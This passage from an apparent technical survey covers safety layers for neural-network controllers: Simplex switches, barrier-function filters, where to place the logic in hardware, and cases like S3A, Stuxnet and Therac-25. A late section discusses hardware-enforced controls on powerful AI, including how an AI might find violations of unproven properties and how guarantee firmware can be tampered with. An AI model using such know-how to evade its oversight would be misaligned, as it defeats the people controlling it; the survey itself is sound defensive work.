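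4. **The model holds.** The machine must go where F predicts.

Engineers can provide a safe action more easily for some machines than for others. A ground robot can usually stop. An ordinary aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circular path that it can keep flying. For a spacecraft, they suggest an orbit that stays clear of other objects.

The proof covers only the moments when the layer runs. A vehicle driving towards a wall can't hit it and return between two checks, but a swinging arm might touch something and swing back in that time. For machines like the arm, engineers also have to verify the path between one state and the next.

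The layer must also run in every period. In the original Simplex design, an operating system crash could stop both the monitor and the safe controller. Abdi and colleagues reduce this risk by running the safe controller first and putting its command in the actuator's buffer. The network runs next. The monitor runs last and replaces the safe command with the network's command only if the latter passes the check. If the network is late or the monitor fails to run, the safe command is already in place. A hardware timer restarts the whole computer if a safe controller misses its expected finishing time, and the computer then reloads its software from read-only memory.

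The guarantee doesn't require the machine to be useful. If the network always commanded full speed ahead, the vehicle would drive up to the wall, stop and stay there, because the layer would block any further forward movement.

### Finding the recoverable set

A short formula describes the vehicle's recoverable set because the vehicle moves along a line and has one brake. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers have to use a smaller set that they can show to be recoverable.

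One established method uses the expression x'Px, where x lists how far each part of the state is from a balanced position and P is a fixed table of numbers. With two state variables, the expression is p₁x₁² + 2p₂x₁x₂ + p₃x₂², and the states where it is less than 1 fill an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more variables. Engineers choose P and the safe controller together, so that no state in the ellipsoid breaks a rule and the expression always falls while the safe controller is in charge. If the value is 0.8 when the safe controller takes over, it cannot rise to 1, so the state stays inside the ellipsoid. Abdi and colleagues mention a Simplex system for automated F-16 landing manoeuvres that used this method.

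P is usually calculated from a simplified, linear model, which is most accurate near the balanced position. For more complicated machines, the layer can instead simulate the safe controller while the machine is running, starting from the predicted next state. It checks that the simulated machine breaks no rule and reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. This avoids describing the whole recoverable set in advance and works better when the surroundings change. But the layer needs more computing power, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise.

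Engineers can also run simulations beforehand and store the results as limits. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues did this in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Their safe controller steered towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead, at no more than 0.5 m/s. They simulated it from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. In runs from the states they accepted as recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path.

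The robot can travel at most 0.05 m in a control period, so they reduced the 0.681 m limit to 0.631 m to make the safe controller take over one step early. This is a reasonable substitute for predicting the next state, which their monitor does not do, but it causes some extra false alarms.

To test the layer in simulation, Jäger and colleagues stopped training one network early so that it would drive badly. On a square track, that network strayed up to 2.753 m from the path by itself, and up to 0.936 m with the Simplex switch. The robot therefore stayed within the 1 metre limit with the switch, but it went well beyond 0.681 m, the worst case estimated from earlier simulations. Jäger and colleagues blame the track's sharp turns, which those simulations had not covered. The check was unsound even after more than a million simulations, and the robot stayed within its limit only because there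 happened to be enough margin above 0.681 m.

The switch also lowered the badly trained network's average speed from 0.805 m/s to 0.500 m/s, partly because the safe controller kept control for at least 12.45 seconds each time it took over. That was the longest it had needed to settle in the simulations. The minimum was needed because switching back and forth too quickly can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. On a gently curving track, the fully trained network had almost the same average speed with and without the switch, which suggests that the safe controller hardly ever took over.

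A sound check can also cause false alarms. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that these methods test whether the safe controller could rescue the machine, rather than whether the network would have stayed safe. Suppose the network tries to steer through a gap beside the wall, but the safe controller can only brake in a straight line. The monitor will reject the command if there isn't room to brake, even when the turn would have worked. One method they review, gatekeeper, reduces these interruptions by looking for the longest time the network could stay in control before the safe controller has to take over. But this requires a forecast of the network's future commands, which is hard to fit into small, fixed logic.

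### A network balancing a pendulum

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026, first released in 2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues tried a Simplex switch on a physical rotary inverted pendulum with a neural controller. In this machine, a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a freely swinging rod upright at the arm's end. Cutting the power would let the rod fall, so the safe controller had to be able to balance it.

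The network's four inputs were the angles and angular velocities of the arm and the rod. It had 128 hidden units and one output, the motor command, for 769 parameters in all. An evolutionary algorithm trained it in simulation over 250 generations, keeping the better half of the networks each time. The much simpler safe controller multiplied each of the four state values, measured from a reference point, by a fixed number and added the results.

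The monitor used an ellipsoid as its estimate of the recoverable set. Every 2 milliseconds it calculated x'Px, which Nesti and colleagues treat as an index of instability. When the index reached 1, the safe controller took over from the network and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevented rapid switching between controllers. The monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. A separate task ran every 4 milliseconds to read the sensors, run the safe controller and send the chosen command to the motor.

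Over 10,000 samples, calculating the index took between 0.174 and 0.382 microseconds. Getting a command from the network, including communication, took up to 3,976 microseconds, about 10,000 times as long as the slowest index calculation. Calculating the index would take no longer for a network with a billion parameters, because it uses only the four state values and P.

When someone pushed the pendulum, the monitor switched to the safe controller as intended. This shows that the mechanism works on a real machine, but a push tests the response to an outside disturbance rather than to a bad command from the network. (Nesti and colleagues also tested a rover.)

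They acknowledge that their monitor can't guarantee safety because it checks the current state instead of predicting the next one. Within one period, a sufficiently bad command could take the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the safe controller couldn't recover. They left out the prediction because time and computing resources were tight, and because the ellipsoid is usually much smaller than the true recoverable set. They report that the problem never occurred in extensive experiments, but recommend that designers account for it.

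The shortage of time is plausible, since the slowest network command left only about 24 microseconds of the 4-millisecond period. But predicting with a linear model would take roughly as much arithmetic as computing the index, so it might have fitted. A more accurate prediction would have taken longer.

The size of the ellipsoid is a better reason, but it only helps if the gap between the ellipsoid and the true edge is wider than the distance the pendulum can move between checks. Nesti and colleagues did not measure this. In simulation, they sampled states on the ellipsoid's surface while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found none from which the safe controller failed. They acknowledge that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. It also did not cover states just outside the surface, where a bad command would take the pendulum. Calculating the largest possible movement in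 one period and lowering the threshold of 1 accordingly would solve this problem without any prediction at run time, as the 0.05 m margin was meant to do for the delivery robot.

### Filters that change the command as little as possible

At 1.3 m from the wall, the Simplex switch responds to a shortfall of 7.5 millimetres by braking at full force, though under the same one-step check the vehicle could safely have accelerated at 0.93 m/s² instead of 1. A safety filter is designed to make this kind of smaller correction. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that filters have rapidly become popular as a way to use uncertified controllers, including neural networks.

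Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside the set of safe states, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the vehicle, one suitable h is d − v²/4, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. The vehicle is safe as long as h never falls below zero.

In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo showed that, under mild conditions, a machine stays in such a set exactly when h is not falling at the edge. A filter that acted only at the edge would intervene very abruptly, however. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain the modern condition, which applies throughout the set:

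dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. With this choice, h can fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In the worst case h shrinks as h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. As with the Simplex switch, the argument holds wherever the original command came from.

To turn this into a limit on commands, engineers need a model of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, in which f describes how the machine moves with no command and g describes the effect of the command. The condition becomes

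L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

where L_f h is the rate at which h would change with no command, and L_g h is how strongly the command affects that rate. The filter then chooses the u closest to the network's command that satisfies the inequality. Because u appears only to the first power, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. With a single inequality and no limits on the actuators, there is even an explicit formula.

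For the vehicle moving towards the wall, dh/dt = −v(1 + a/2), where a is the acceleration. The inequality therefore reduces to a ≤ 2(γh/v − 1), and the filter sends whichever is smaller, this limit or the network's command. In other words, it is a clamp whose limit changes with distance and speed. At 2 m/s, the choice of γ makes a large difference:

| γ (per second) | Highest acceleration allowed 1.5 m from the wall | Highest acceleration allowed 1.3 m from the wall | Distance at which the filter starts to reduce a command of +1 m/s² |
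|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 m/s² | −1.7 m/s² | 4.0 m |
| 5 | +0.5 m/s² | −0.5 m/s² | 1.6 m |
| 10 | +3.0 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² | 1.3 m |

Raising γ makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. The filter intervenes as little as the chosen inequality allows, which can be more than safety requires. With γ = 1, it brakes hard in places where the Simplex check would let the vehicle accelerate.

The bottom row also shows a timing problem. With γ = 10 and 1.3 m of clear floor, the filter passes the +1 m/s² command that the one-step check rejected. The inequality holds when the filter checks it, but the vehicle then keeps accelerating for 0.1 seconds, and h falls to −7.5 millimetres. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a short enough control period keeps such violations as small as the designer likes. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data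 Systems* (2024) avoids them by using a condition with an added margin that covers the time between updates.

Choosing h is the hardest part. It has to account for the stopping distance as well as the distance to the wall, d. If h = d, then dh/dt = −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter has nothing to adjust to satisfy the inequality. Including the stopping distance brings in the acceleration and ensures that a safe action exists, because full braking makes dh/dt exactly zero. For more complicated machines with limited actuators, Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough set of this kind the key challenge.

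Singletary and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty in their F-16 tests. Their system, Guardrails, simulates a level 180-degree turn as its backup manoeuvre and works out how much margin, h, would remain. It then sends (1 − λ) times the pilot's command plus λ times the backup command, where λ = e^(−βh) and β is a positive constant. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. This method avoids solving an optimisation problem during flight, but it does not find the closest safe command.

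Guardrails needed an eight-variable model of the aircraft, a formula for each limit and the backup manoeuvre. The model treated the F-16 as a single point and ignored wind. The aircraft still stayed within its altitude limits and permitted airspace in all 14 tests, although the pilot deliberately tried to breach them. The results are encouraging for neural controllers because the layer did not rely on the pilot's cooperation, but a network could fail in ways that a test pilot would not think to try.

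The aircraft also bobbed up and down near its altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them, because λ kept rising and falling. Filters can also trap a system in endless loops or at unwanted resting points, according to Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. For example, if a robot's destination is directly behind a pillar, the network may keep commanding it forward while the filter keeps cancelling the command, so the robot stays safe but never reaches its destination.

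Some researchers try to reduce these drawbacks by training part of the safety mechanism. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* that fixed, hand-tuned settings such as γ often make a filter too cautious for its network. They train the network and the settings together and enforce the inequality inside the controller. Their method still starts from a valid barrier function, but engineers can no longer replace the network without changing the safety layer.

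*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) goes further and uses a trained neural network as the barrier function. It measures how well the network approximates the true safe set but does not certify it, and the filter can violate the inequality at a penalty during use. A learned barrier may give a robot more freedom to move in surroundings for which nobody can write down h, but verifying this layer means verifying a neural network.

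## What changes when the safety logic moves into separate hardware?

The proof behind the Simplex switch assumes that the safety layer runs in every control period and that nothing has altered its logic. Many early Simplex designs ran everything on one processor under one operating system. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* that these designs protect a machine only from mistakes in the untrusted controller's own logic. Moving the safety layer to separate hardware doesn't change the switching rule or the proof, but fewer other parts of the system have to work for the proof to apply.

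### Seven places to run the same rule

The rule that stops a vehicle before it hits a wall needs only a speed, a distance and a few multiplications, so an engineer could put it almost anywhere in the machine.

The cheapest place to put the safety rule is inside the program that runs the network. The rule can then be as complicated as the engineer likes, but a memory error anywhere in the program can overwrite it. Neural networks usually run on large frameworks such as PyTorch, which rely on many third-party libraries. Nesti and colleagues note that programmers wrote these frameworks without following safety-related practices.

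If the safety layer runs as a separate process, the operating system keeps the layer and the controller out of each other's memory. For drones, *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) proposes containers, which are groups of processes that the operating system confines more tightly. Containers on the same computer still share one operating system's core, so a fault there can stop them all.

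A hypervisor is a small program that runs beneath several operating systems and divides the processor cores, memory and devices among them. Each operating system, with its share, is a virtual machine. Nesti and colleagues ran their pendulum's neural network in a Linux virtual machine with three cores and 2 gigabytes of memory. The safe controller and monitor ran in another, with one core, 256 megabytes of memory and a small real-time operating system that could keep running if Linux crashed.

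The two virtual machines still shared a chip. Jagtap and colleagues warn that most commercial multicore chips isolate faults poorly, since a fault in a core with the highest privileges may disrupt the power or clock settings of the whole chip. Reserving those privileges for a hypervisor probably removes much of this risk, but engineers then have to verify the hypervisor.

A separate processor has its own memory and can have its own clock and power supply. It still runs software, which someone can usually update.

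A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip of small logic elements that engineers connect into a circuit by loading a configuration. The circuit needs no operating system. Calculating the pendulum's instability index, x'Px, from four state values takes about 20 multiplications and 9 additions, which is a small job for an FPGA. Simulating the safe controller several seconds ahead takes far more arithmetic. Engineers can also build a whole processor inside an FPGA, as Díaz-Alonso and co-authors did for a platform that runs safety-critical and ordinary functions side by side. A safety layer that runs on such a processor is still software and can have the usual software faults.

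A fixed-function chip can hold the same circuit with connections fixed at the factory, so it has no configuration to replace. The simplest option is a relay or a mechanical stop. For example, a switch at the end of a robot arm's track can cut the motor's power when the arm touches it. The switch works whatever the computers are doing, but it can't take the arm's speed into account.

| Where the layer runs | What else can disable it | Who or what can rewrite it | How complex a rule it can hold |
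|---|---|---|---|
| Same program as the network | Any serious fault in that program, the operating system or the processor | Any code in the program, even by accident | Almost any |
| Separate process | Faults in the operating system or the processor | An administrator, or an attacker who controls the operating system | Almost any |
| Separate virtual machine | Faults in its own operating system, the hypervisor or the shared chip | Whoever controls the hypervisor or the stored software | Almost any, with a smaller share of the chip |
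| Separate processor | Faults in its own software or power supply | Whoever can install its software | A Simplex switch, a filter or a short simulation |
| FPGA | Faults in the chip or its power supply | Whoever can load a new configuration | A Simplex switch or a simple filter |
| Fixed-function chip | Faults in the chip or its power supply | Nobody, short of replacing the chip | Much the same as an FPGA, but settled at manufacture |
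| Relay or mechanical stop | Stuck contacts or broken parts | Nobody, though a person with tools can bypass it | A single limit |

The rows are only roughly ordered by security. A separate processor that accepts updates by radio may be easier to rewrite than a virtual machine whose hypervisor starts from read-only memory. The lower rows also limit how complex the safety rule can be. A relay that nobody can hack is little use if the hazard depends on a combination of speed, distance and braking strength.

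### System-Level Simplex

In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (2009), Bak, Chivukula and colleagues moved the safe controller and the switch out of software. They argued that in earlier designs, even a formally verified safety program remained vulnerable to errors in the operating system, the microprocessor and the middleware, the software that connects programs to each other. They kept the complex controller on the microprocessor and put the trusted parts on an FPGA that depended on none of these.

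Moving logic into a circuit can introduce new mistakes, because someone has to translate the design into hardware. Bak and colleagues automated much of this translation. Their process built a description of the system in AADL, a language for specifying how hardware and software components fit together, and checked it automatically. It then generated the circuit's code in VHDL, a language that chip-design tools can turn into hardware. This guards against errors such as connecting the wrong signal to the brake. It would not catch a wrong number in the original specification, because the tools would carry that number into the circuit.

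In his 2009 thesis, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture*, Bak used model checking while designing the switch for an industrial case study. In model checking, a program explores the states that a model of the logic can reach and looks for any that break a rule. Bak generated verified VHDL from the result.

Model checking is one reason to keep the layer small. A circuit with 20 bits of memory has about a million possible states, and each extra bit doubles the number. Model checkers can avoid going through every state individually, but a small switch is still far easier to check than an operating system.

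Bak and colleagues tested their design on an inverted pendulum by deliberately causing faults in the controller software and the operating system, and the system withstood them. This is good evidence that the safe controller no longer needed the operating system. The test is weaker evidence that the design can withstand microprocessor faults. The main argument for that is that the FPGA does not use the microprocessor.

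They also designed a cardiac pacemaker and compared its safety guarantees with those of a previous-generation model, but did not compare results in patients. A pacemaker is a demanding example because switching it off is unsafe for a patient whose heart depends on it. The hardware has to keep pacing the heart after the complex software fails, so a relay that cuts the power would be the wrong safety layer.

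### S3A and infected controllers

The 2009 design was mainly a defence against accidents. Later, the Stuxnet worm got into a Siemens industrial control system and reprogrammed its programmable logic controller (PLC), a dedicated computer that controlled motors. One motor normally ran at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. The worm set it to 1,410 hertz, then 2, then 1,604, and hid the changes from the engineers. Controlling the motor from separate hardware didn't protect it, because the worm could rewrite the PLC's program.

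In *S3A* (2013), Mohan, Bak and colleagues adapted System-Level Simplex to defend against this kind of attack. A Linux computer ran the main controller for an inverted pendulum on a cart, while an FPGA held the safe controller, the switch and a new timing monitor. Fifty times a second, the computer read the sensor values from the FPGA and wrote back a motor command. The FPGA then chose between this command and the safe controller's.

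The timing monitor relied on simple control programs taking almost the same time on every run, which was about 5 microseconds for this one. The computer sent the FPGA a message when the control program started, another when it finished, and more while the computer was idle, so that malware could not run unnoticed in the gaps. If the control program took less than 4.6 microseconds or more than 5.7, the FPGA switched to the safe controller.

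To imitate malware, Mohan and colleagues added a loop of arithmetic to the control program and ran it 1, 10 or 100 times. Even one pass pushed the program's running time outside its normal range, which was only about 0.6 microseconds wide. The monitor could detect the change within 5.7 microseconds.

A clever attacker might imitate the correct timing, so they also tested the switch without the timing monitor. They took over the controller and sent the motor its maximum voltage in the direction that would topple the pendulum fastest. From the pendulum's movement alone, the switch detected the attack after five control periods, or 100 milliseconds, and the safe controller could still take over in time. (A table in the paper prints 10 milliseconds, but five periods at 50 per second make 100.)

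The timing monitor was therefore about 17,000 times faster than the switch, but the two detect different things. The monitor flags unfamiliar code, which might be harmless, before the code has moved anything. The switch responds when the pendulum is in danger, whatever the cause, so only the switch protects it from an attacker who has learned to imitate the timing of familiar code.

The timing check would be hard to transfer to a neural controller. Mohan and colleagues got their narrow range of 0.6 microseconds by disabling interrupts while the control program ran and turning off a neighbouring processor core. In the pendulum experiment by Nesti and colleagues, getting a command from the network took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds, a range about 6,000 times wider. An attacker could also replace the network's weights without adding code. The altered network would perform the same multiplications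 with different numbers, so it would take practically the same time.

Mohan and colleagues say that nobody should be able to reconfigure the FPGA while the machine runs. For a finished product, they suggest a fixed chip, a trusted processor or an FPGA with its programmability turned off. They acknowledge that the switch protects only against dangers it has been set up to detect. A switch that did not monitor the motor's frequency would have let Stuxnet's commands through.

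### The return to a single computer

Extra hardware costs money, takes up space and uses power, and several later designs tried to do without it. One of them, by Abdi and colleagues, restarts the whole computer after a fault. Each critical task saves its last finish time in a small memory that survives the restart. The computer compares these times with an external clock to find out which tasks it must run again.

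Jagtap and colleagues extended the idea to machines with more complicated physics and allowed the main controller to be a neural network. They tested it on an inverted pendulum and a laboratory helicopter by injecting faults. The actuators hold their last command while the computer restarts, so the switch must check that a command would be safe both for one control period and for one control period plus a restart.

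For the vehicle heading for a wall at 2 m/s, this makes a large difference. Suppose a restart takes 0.5 seconds, the control period is 0.1 seconds and the network asks for an acceleration of 1 m/s²:

1. If the computer fails straight after sending the command, the vehicle accelerates for 0.6 seconds. It travels 2 × 0.6 + ½ × 1 × 0.6² = 1.38 m and reaches 2.6 m/s.
2. At that speed, with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s², it needs another 2.6²/(2 × 2) = 1.69 m to stop.
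3. The switch can allow the command only if at least 3.07 m of floor is clear.

The figure was 1.3075 m with the safe controller on its own chip. The restart design saves the cost of that chip, but the vehicle has to keep further from walls. If a machine falls over quickly, a long restart may leave no states from which it can recover.

Both restart designs assume that a fault stops the trusted software rather than making it give a wrong answer. Abdi and colleagues also assume that faults do not come too close together. These assumptions are reasonable for crashes, but an attacker who controls the operating system would prefer to alter the safe controller and leave it running, so that no missed deadline triggers a restart. S3A's separate chip was designed to protect against this attacker, and the restart designs offer weaker protection.

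Nesti and colleagues' 2026 design also uses one chip, divided by a hypervisor, partly because several boards would take up too much space and use too much power in a small robot. Their second test machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove along corridors. Its network generated speed commands, and a monitor reduced the speed near obstacles or stopped the rover. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond control period. In another test, the experimenters doubled the network's output through an internet connection. The monitor cut the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the course without a collision.

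The second test exercised the speed limits more than the hypervisor, since nobody tried to break out of the network's virtual machine. Nesti and colleagues accept that the test might not count as a proper cyber-attack. The trusted side was also no longer small. It ran both a cut-down Ubuntu Linux and ROS 2, a large collection of robotics software, and they found that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Anderson's requirement that someone be able to verify the whole mechanism would be difficult to meet in this system.

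Other recent research adds more logic to the layer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose safety layer can switch among several safe controllers, which gives the main controller more freedom. The tests included a main controller that had learned by imitating examples. In a simulation that used the same equations as the design, the layer needed to predict only one step ahead. The experimenters used a second simulator, which included effects those equations left out, to find how far ahead the layer needed to look. Tests on the real robot gave a similar answer. This kind of layer would be easier to adjust in software than to fix permanently in a chip.

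### The only path to the actuators

Even a perfect safety layer on its own chip does nothing if the neural network's computer can reach the motors another way. A car's brakes, for example, have their own electronic control unit, but it exchanges messages with the car's other units over a shared network called the CAN bus. Mohan and colleagues describe work by University of Washington researchers who exploited weaknesses in this bus to get into virtually any control unit in a car. They could disable the brakes or stop the engine, whatever the driver did. The brake controller was in a separate box, but other boxes could still interfere with it.

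A safety layer must therefore hold the only path to the actuators, which depends on the wiring as much as the logic. Mohan and colleagues' pendulum came with its sensors and motor set up to connect to a computer. They rerouted both through an Arduino microcontroller that communicated with the FPGA, so the Linux computer could reach the motor only through the FPGA. But because the Arduino sat between the FPGA and the motor, the pendulum's safety also depended on the Arduino's software.

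With a hypervisor, a configuration file does part of the same job. Nesti and colleagues gave the network's virtual machine no direct access to any device in the pendulum's control loop. On the rover, only the trusted virtual machine could use the ports to the motors and the lidar, a laser distance sensor. The network's virtual machine had the camera and the internet connection. This division is sensible because the monitor did not use the camera, so tampering with the camera could corrupt the network's input but not the monitor's.

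A mistake in that file could defeat the protection. If an engineer assigned the motor port to the wrong virtual machine, the hypervisor would enforce that assignment, and the network would drive the motors without any check. The GEC 4000 had the same weakness in its system tables.

Nucleus held the only path to the machine's devices, at least for normal processes. It checked which process issued a command and which memory the device would use, but not the command's physical effects. In the Sheffield strip mill, a process with access to a roller's motor could presumably have requested any speed that the motor's controller accepted. A safety layer needs the same control over devices, plus a rule about the physical effects of commands.

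Engineers can look for forgotten paths by disconnecting the layer's output and then trying to move the machine from the network's computer in every way they can think of. Any movement means another path exists. If nothing moves, the test has ruled out only the paths they tried, so it can't replace tracing every cable, radio link and diagnostic socket.

Because the safety layer holds the only path, the machine also stops working when the layer does. Dörr, Sandmann and colleagues faced this problem in a successor to System-Level Simplex, described in *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance in Inherently Redundant Fail-Operational Systems* (2020). They put a small "proxy unit" between each set of devices and two processors. If one processor fails, the proxy stops forwarding its messages and the other processor takes over its essential work. In a prototype with a control period of 4 milliseconds,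 the changeover took less than 5 milliseconds.

Dörr and colleagues recognised that a faulty proxy could easily make the whole system unsafe, so they propose building each proxy in triplicate and taking a majority vote. This hides any single random hardware fault, but it would not hide a design mistake, because all three copies would contain it. They leave deliberate attacks out of their analysis.

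Machines that can safely stop have a cheaper option. National Instruments, which sells industrial controllers that send most of their inputs and outputs through an FPGA, recommends storing a safe value for every output in the FPGA. The outputs can then go to their safe values even if the main processor fails, as long as the FPGA and the output hardware still work. Even so, *Fail-Safe Logic Design Strategies Within Modern FPGA Architectures* (Bhakta et al., 2025) notes that complex systems nearly always need redundant components to detect a failure and return to a safe state.

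### Proposals from AI safety researchers

Some AI safety researchers want hardware to enforce rules on AI systems far more capable than a pendulum controller. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action meets a formal specification before allowing it. They would apply these to drones, robots, DNA synthesisers and the chips that run AI.

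A drone's AI might submit a flight plan together with a mathematical proof that the plan satisfies the specification, such as staying out of a restricted area. The hardware would check the proof and let the drone fly only if the proof is valid. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Checking a proof is easy even though finding one can be extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for one formal system that takes only 300 lines of Python.

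Unlike a Simplex switch, a proof checker can leave the difficult reasoning to the untrusted AI, because a wrong proof will fail the check. A Simplex switch has to determine whether a command is safe, so its designers need to find the recoverable set in advance. With a proof checker, the hardware could stay small while the rules became more complicated.

A proof for every command might take much longer than the 4 milliseconds the pendulum's network had to produce one number. If a proof arrives late while a drone is in the air, refusing to act is dangerous, so the drone would still need something like a safe controller. Proving the whole flight safe in advance would avoid the time limit, but the proof would have to allow for gusts and obstacles that nobody could foresee.

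AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2023, so the harder part may now be describing the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro list two related open problems: bounding the errors in a mathematical model of a physical device, and building sensors whose readings are provably valid.

One argument is that if a safety property has no proof, some way of violating it must exist, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This is a good reason not to rely on tests when the adversary is capable. But the argument applies to a formal model, and a violation in the model may be physically impossible in the real machine. It is more dangerous when the proof is valid but the real machine departs from the model.

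Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect most powerful deployed systems to be neural networks. They want AI to discover useful algorithms and then turn them into ordinary code with proofs attached. Their proposal covers neural controllers mainly through the weaker requirement that even an inscrutable AI must supply a proof for each action it recommends. Some rules could change, and "meta-contracts" would govern those changes, for example by specifying a voting procedure.

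In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a way for rival states to verify claims about AI development, such as how much computing went into training a model, without seeing the model itself. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that could inspect everything going in or out. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate mechanism would erase the secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

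The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as by stopping a training run above an agreed size. Petrie and colleagues want these rules to be easy to change, although the enclosure and the processor's position are meant to resist change. Depending on the arrangement, the chip's owner or a group of states could update the rules, and the processor could block a chip that had not installed an update for three months. With Nucleus, by contrast, GEC put the rules for checking messages into firmware and left only the permissions in tables.

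In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a choice of placement much like the one robot engineers face. Software on the computers that manage the AI chips would be the quickest to introduce, but it is easy to replace. Firmware is harder to replace because many chips accept only versions signed by the manufacturer, but an attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment. Building the guarantee processor into new AI chips would give the best security, but they estimate that those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

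For stronger guarantees, they propose an "interlock", which puts the guarantee processor directly on the chip's data path. One way is to modify the network interface through which the AI chip exchanges data with other chips. The guarantee then doesn't have to rely on the chip's internal workings. This applies the only-path condition to data instead of motor commands.

A robot's safety layer protects people from the robot's controller, and the owner usually wants the layer to work. The guarantee processor needs the sealed enclosure because it has to resist tampering by the chip's owner, who may be a government with skilled engineers and plenty of time. Neither device can replace the other, because the guarantee processor limits training runs and the safety layer monitors the robot's physical behavior.

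Petrie and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that military drones could carry guarantee processors to verify what limits their makers had programmed into them. They think it would be very difficult to make sure that nobody swapped out the chip once a conflict began.

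## Which failures of a learned controller does a fixed layer catch?

A safety layer checks commands regardless of what caused them. A network might command a vehicle to accelerate towards a nearby wall because it was poorly trained, a weight was corrupted, an intruder interfered, or the wall is made of glass and unlike anything in the training data. The layer receives the same command in each case and blocks it. It can therefore catch failures that nobody predicted, as long as they result in a command that its rule classes as unsafe, or in no command at all.

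Some of the best evidence for this comes from the 1980s and involves no neural networks.

### One software fault in two radiation machines

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays, and a PDP-11 minicomputer controlled each machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces how their safety designs came to differ. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company, CGR, made the Therac-20 by adding a computer to an older machine that could work without one, and they kept the older machine's protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL then designed the Therac-25 around its computer, relied on software for much of the patient protection, and left out some of the hardware protection. It also reused software routines from the Therac-20.

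Both machines had a fault that only a fast operator could trigger. Once the operator had entered the type and energy of the beam, the software took about 8 seconds to set the magnets. If the operator went back, changed the entry and returned to the command line within that time, one part of the program used the new entry and another part used the old one. The turntable in front of the beam could then be positioned for one treatment while the beam was set for another. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in April 1986, AECL reproduced the fault and measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam, compared with around 200 rads for a normal single dose.

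Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found the same fault in a Therac-20. Its fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class of students began using it, then stopped tripping for months. Some of the students' unusual edits to their entries triggered the fault, but the protective circuits kept the beam off each time. The fault was a nuisance in Chicago, but between June 1985 and January 1987 the 11 Therac-25s gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died.

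The machines differed in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but it is unusually close to one. The protective circuits also worked even though nobody knew the fault existed. Fixing faults one at a time was less reliable. In April 1986 AECL told hospitals to disable the key that operators used to go back and edit. Nine months later a Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, overdosed another patient, and investigators could not reproduce the conditions that caused it. AECL's eventual repairs included a circuit that shut off the beam, independently of the software, after a single pulse above a fixed threshold. The software had previously waited for three high readings, which took 0.3 seconds.

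The Therac-20's protection also hid the fault. Fuses at the Chicago centre had been blowing ever since it acquired the machine, and AECL had meanwhile copied Therac-20 routines into a machine with less protection. If someone had investigated the fuses earlier, they might have found the fault before it hurt anyone. A machine with a safety layer should therefore record every intervention, because each one may indicate a problem with the controller.

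Not all engineers went back to independent hardware after the Therac-25 accidents. Some 30 years later, Leveson observed in the retrospective *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Extreme and erratic commands

The corridor rover built by Nesti and colleagues is a physical test of a speed-limiting layer. The trusted software reduced the lidar's thousands of points to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to either side. Those distances determined which of three safety zones applied. The outermost zone capped the speed at 1.5 m/s and the next at 1 m/s. In the innermost zone the rover stopped, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

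The wheels slid on the corridor floor, so Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment instead of calculating them. To check the forward zones, they replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s and pointed the rover at an obstacle. The caps slowed it in stages, and it stopped in time.

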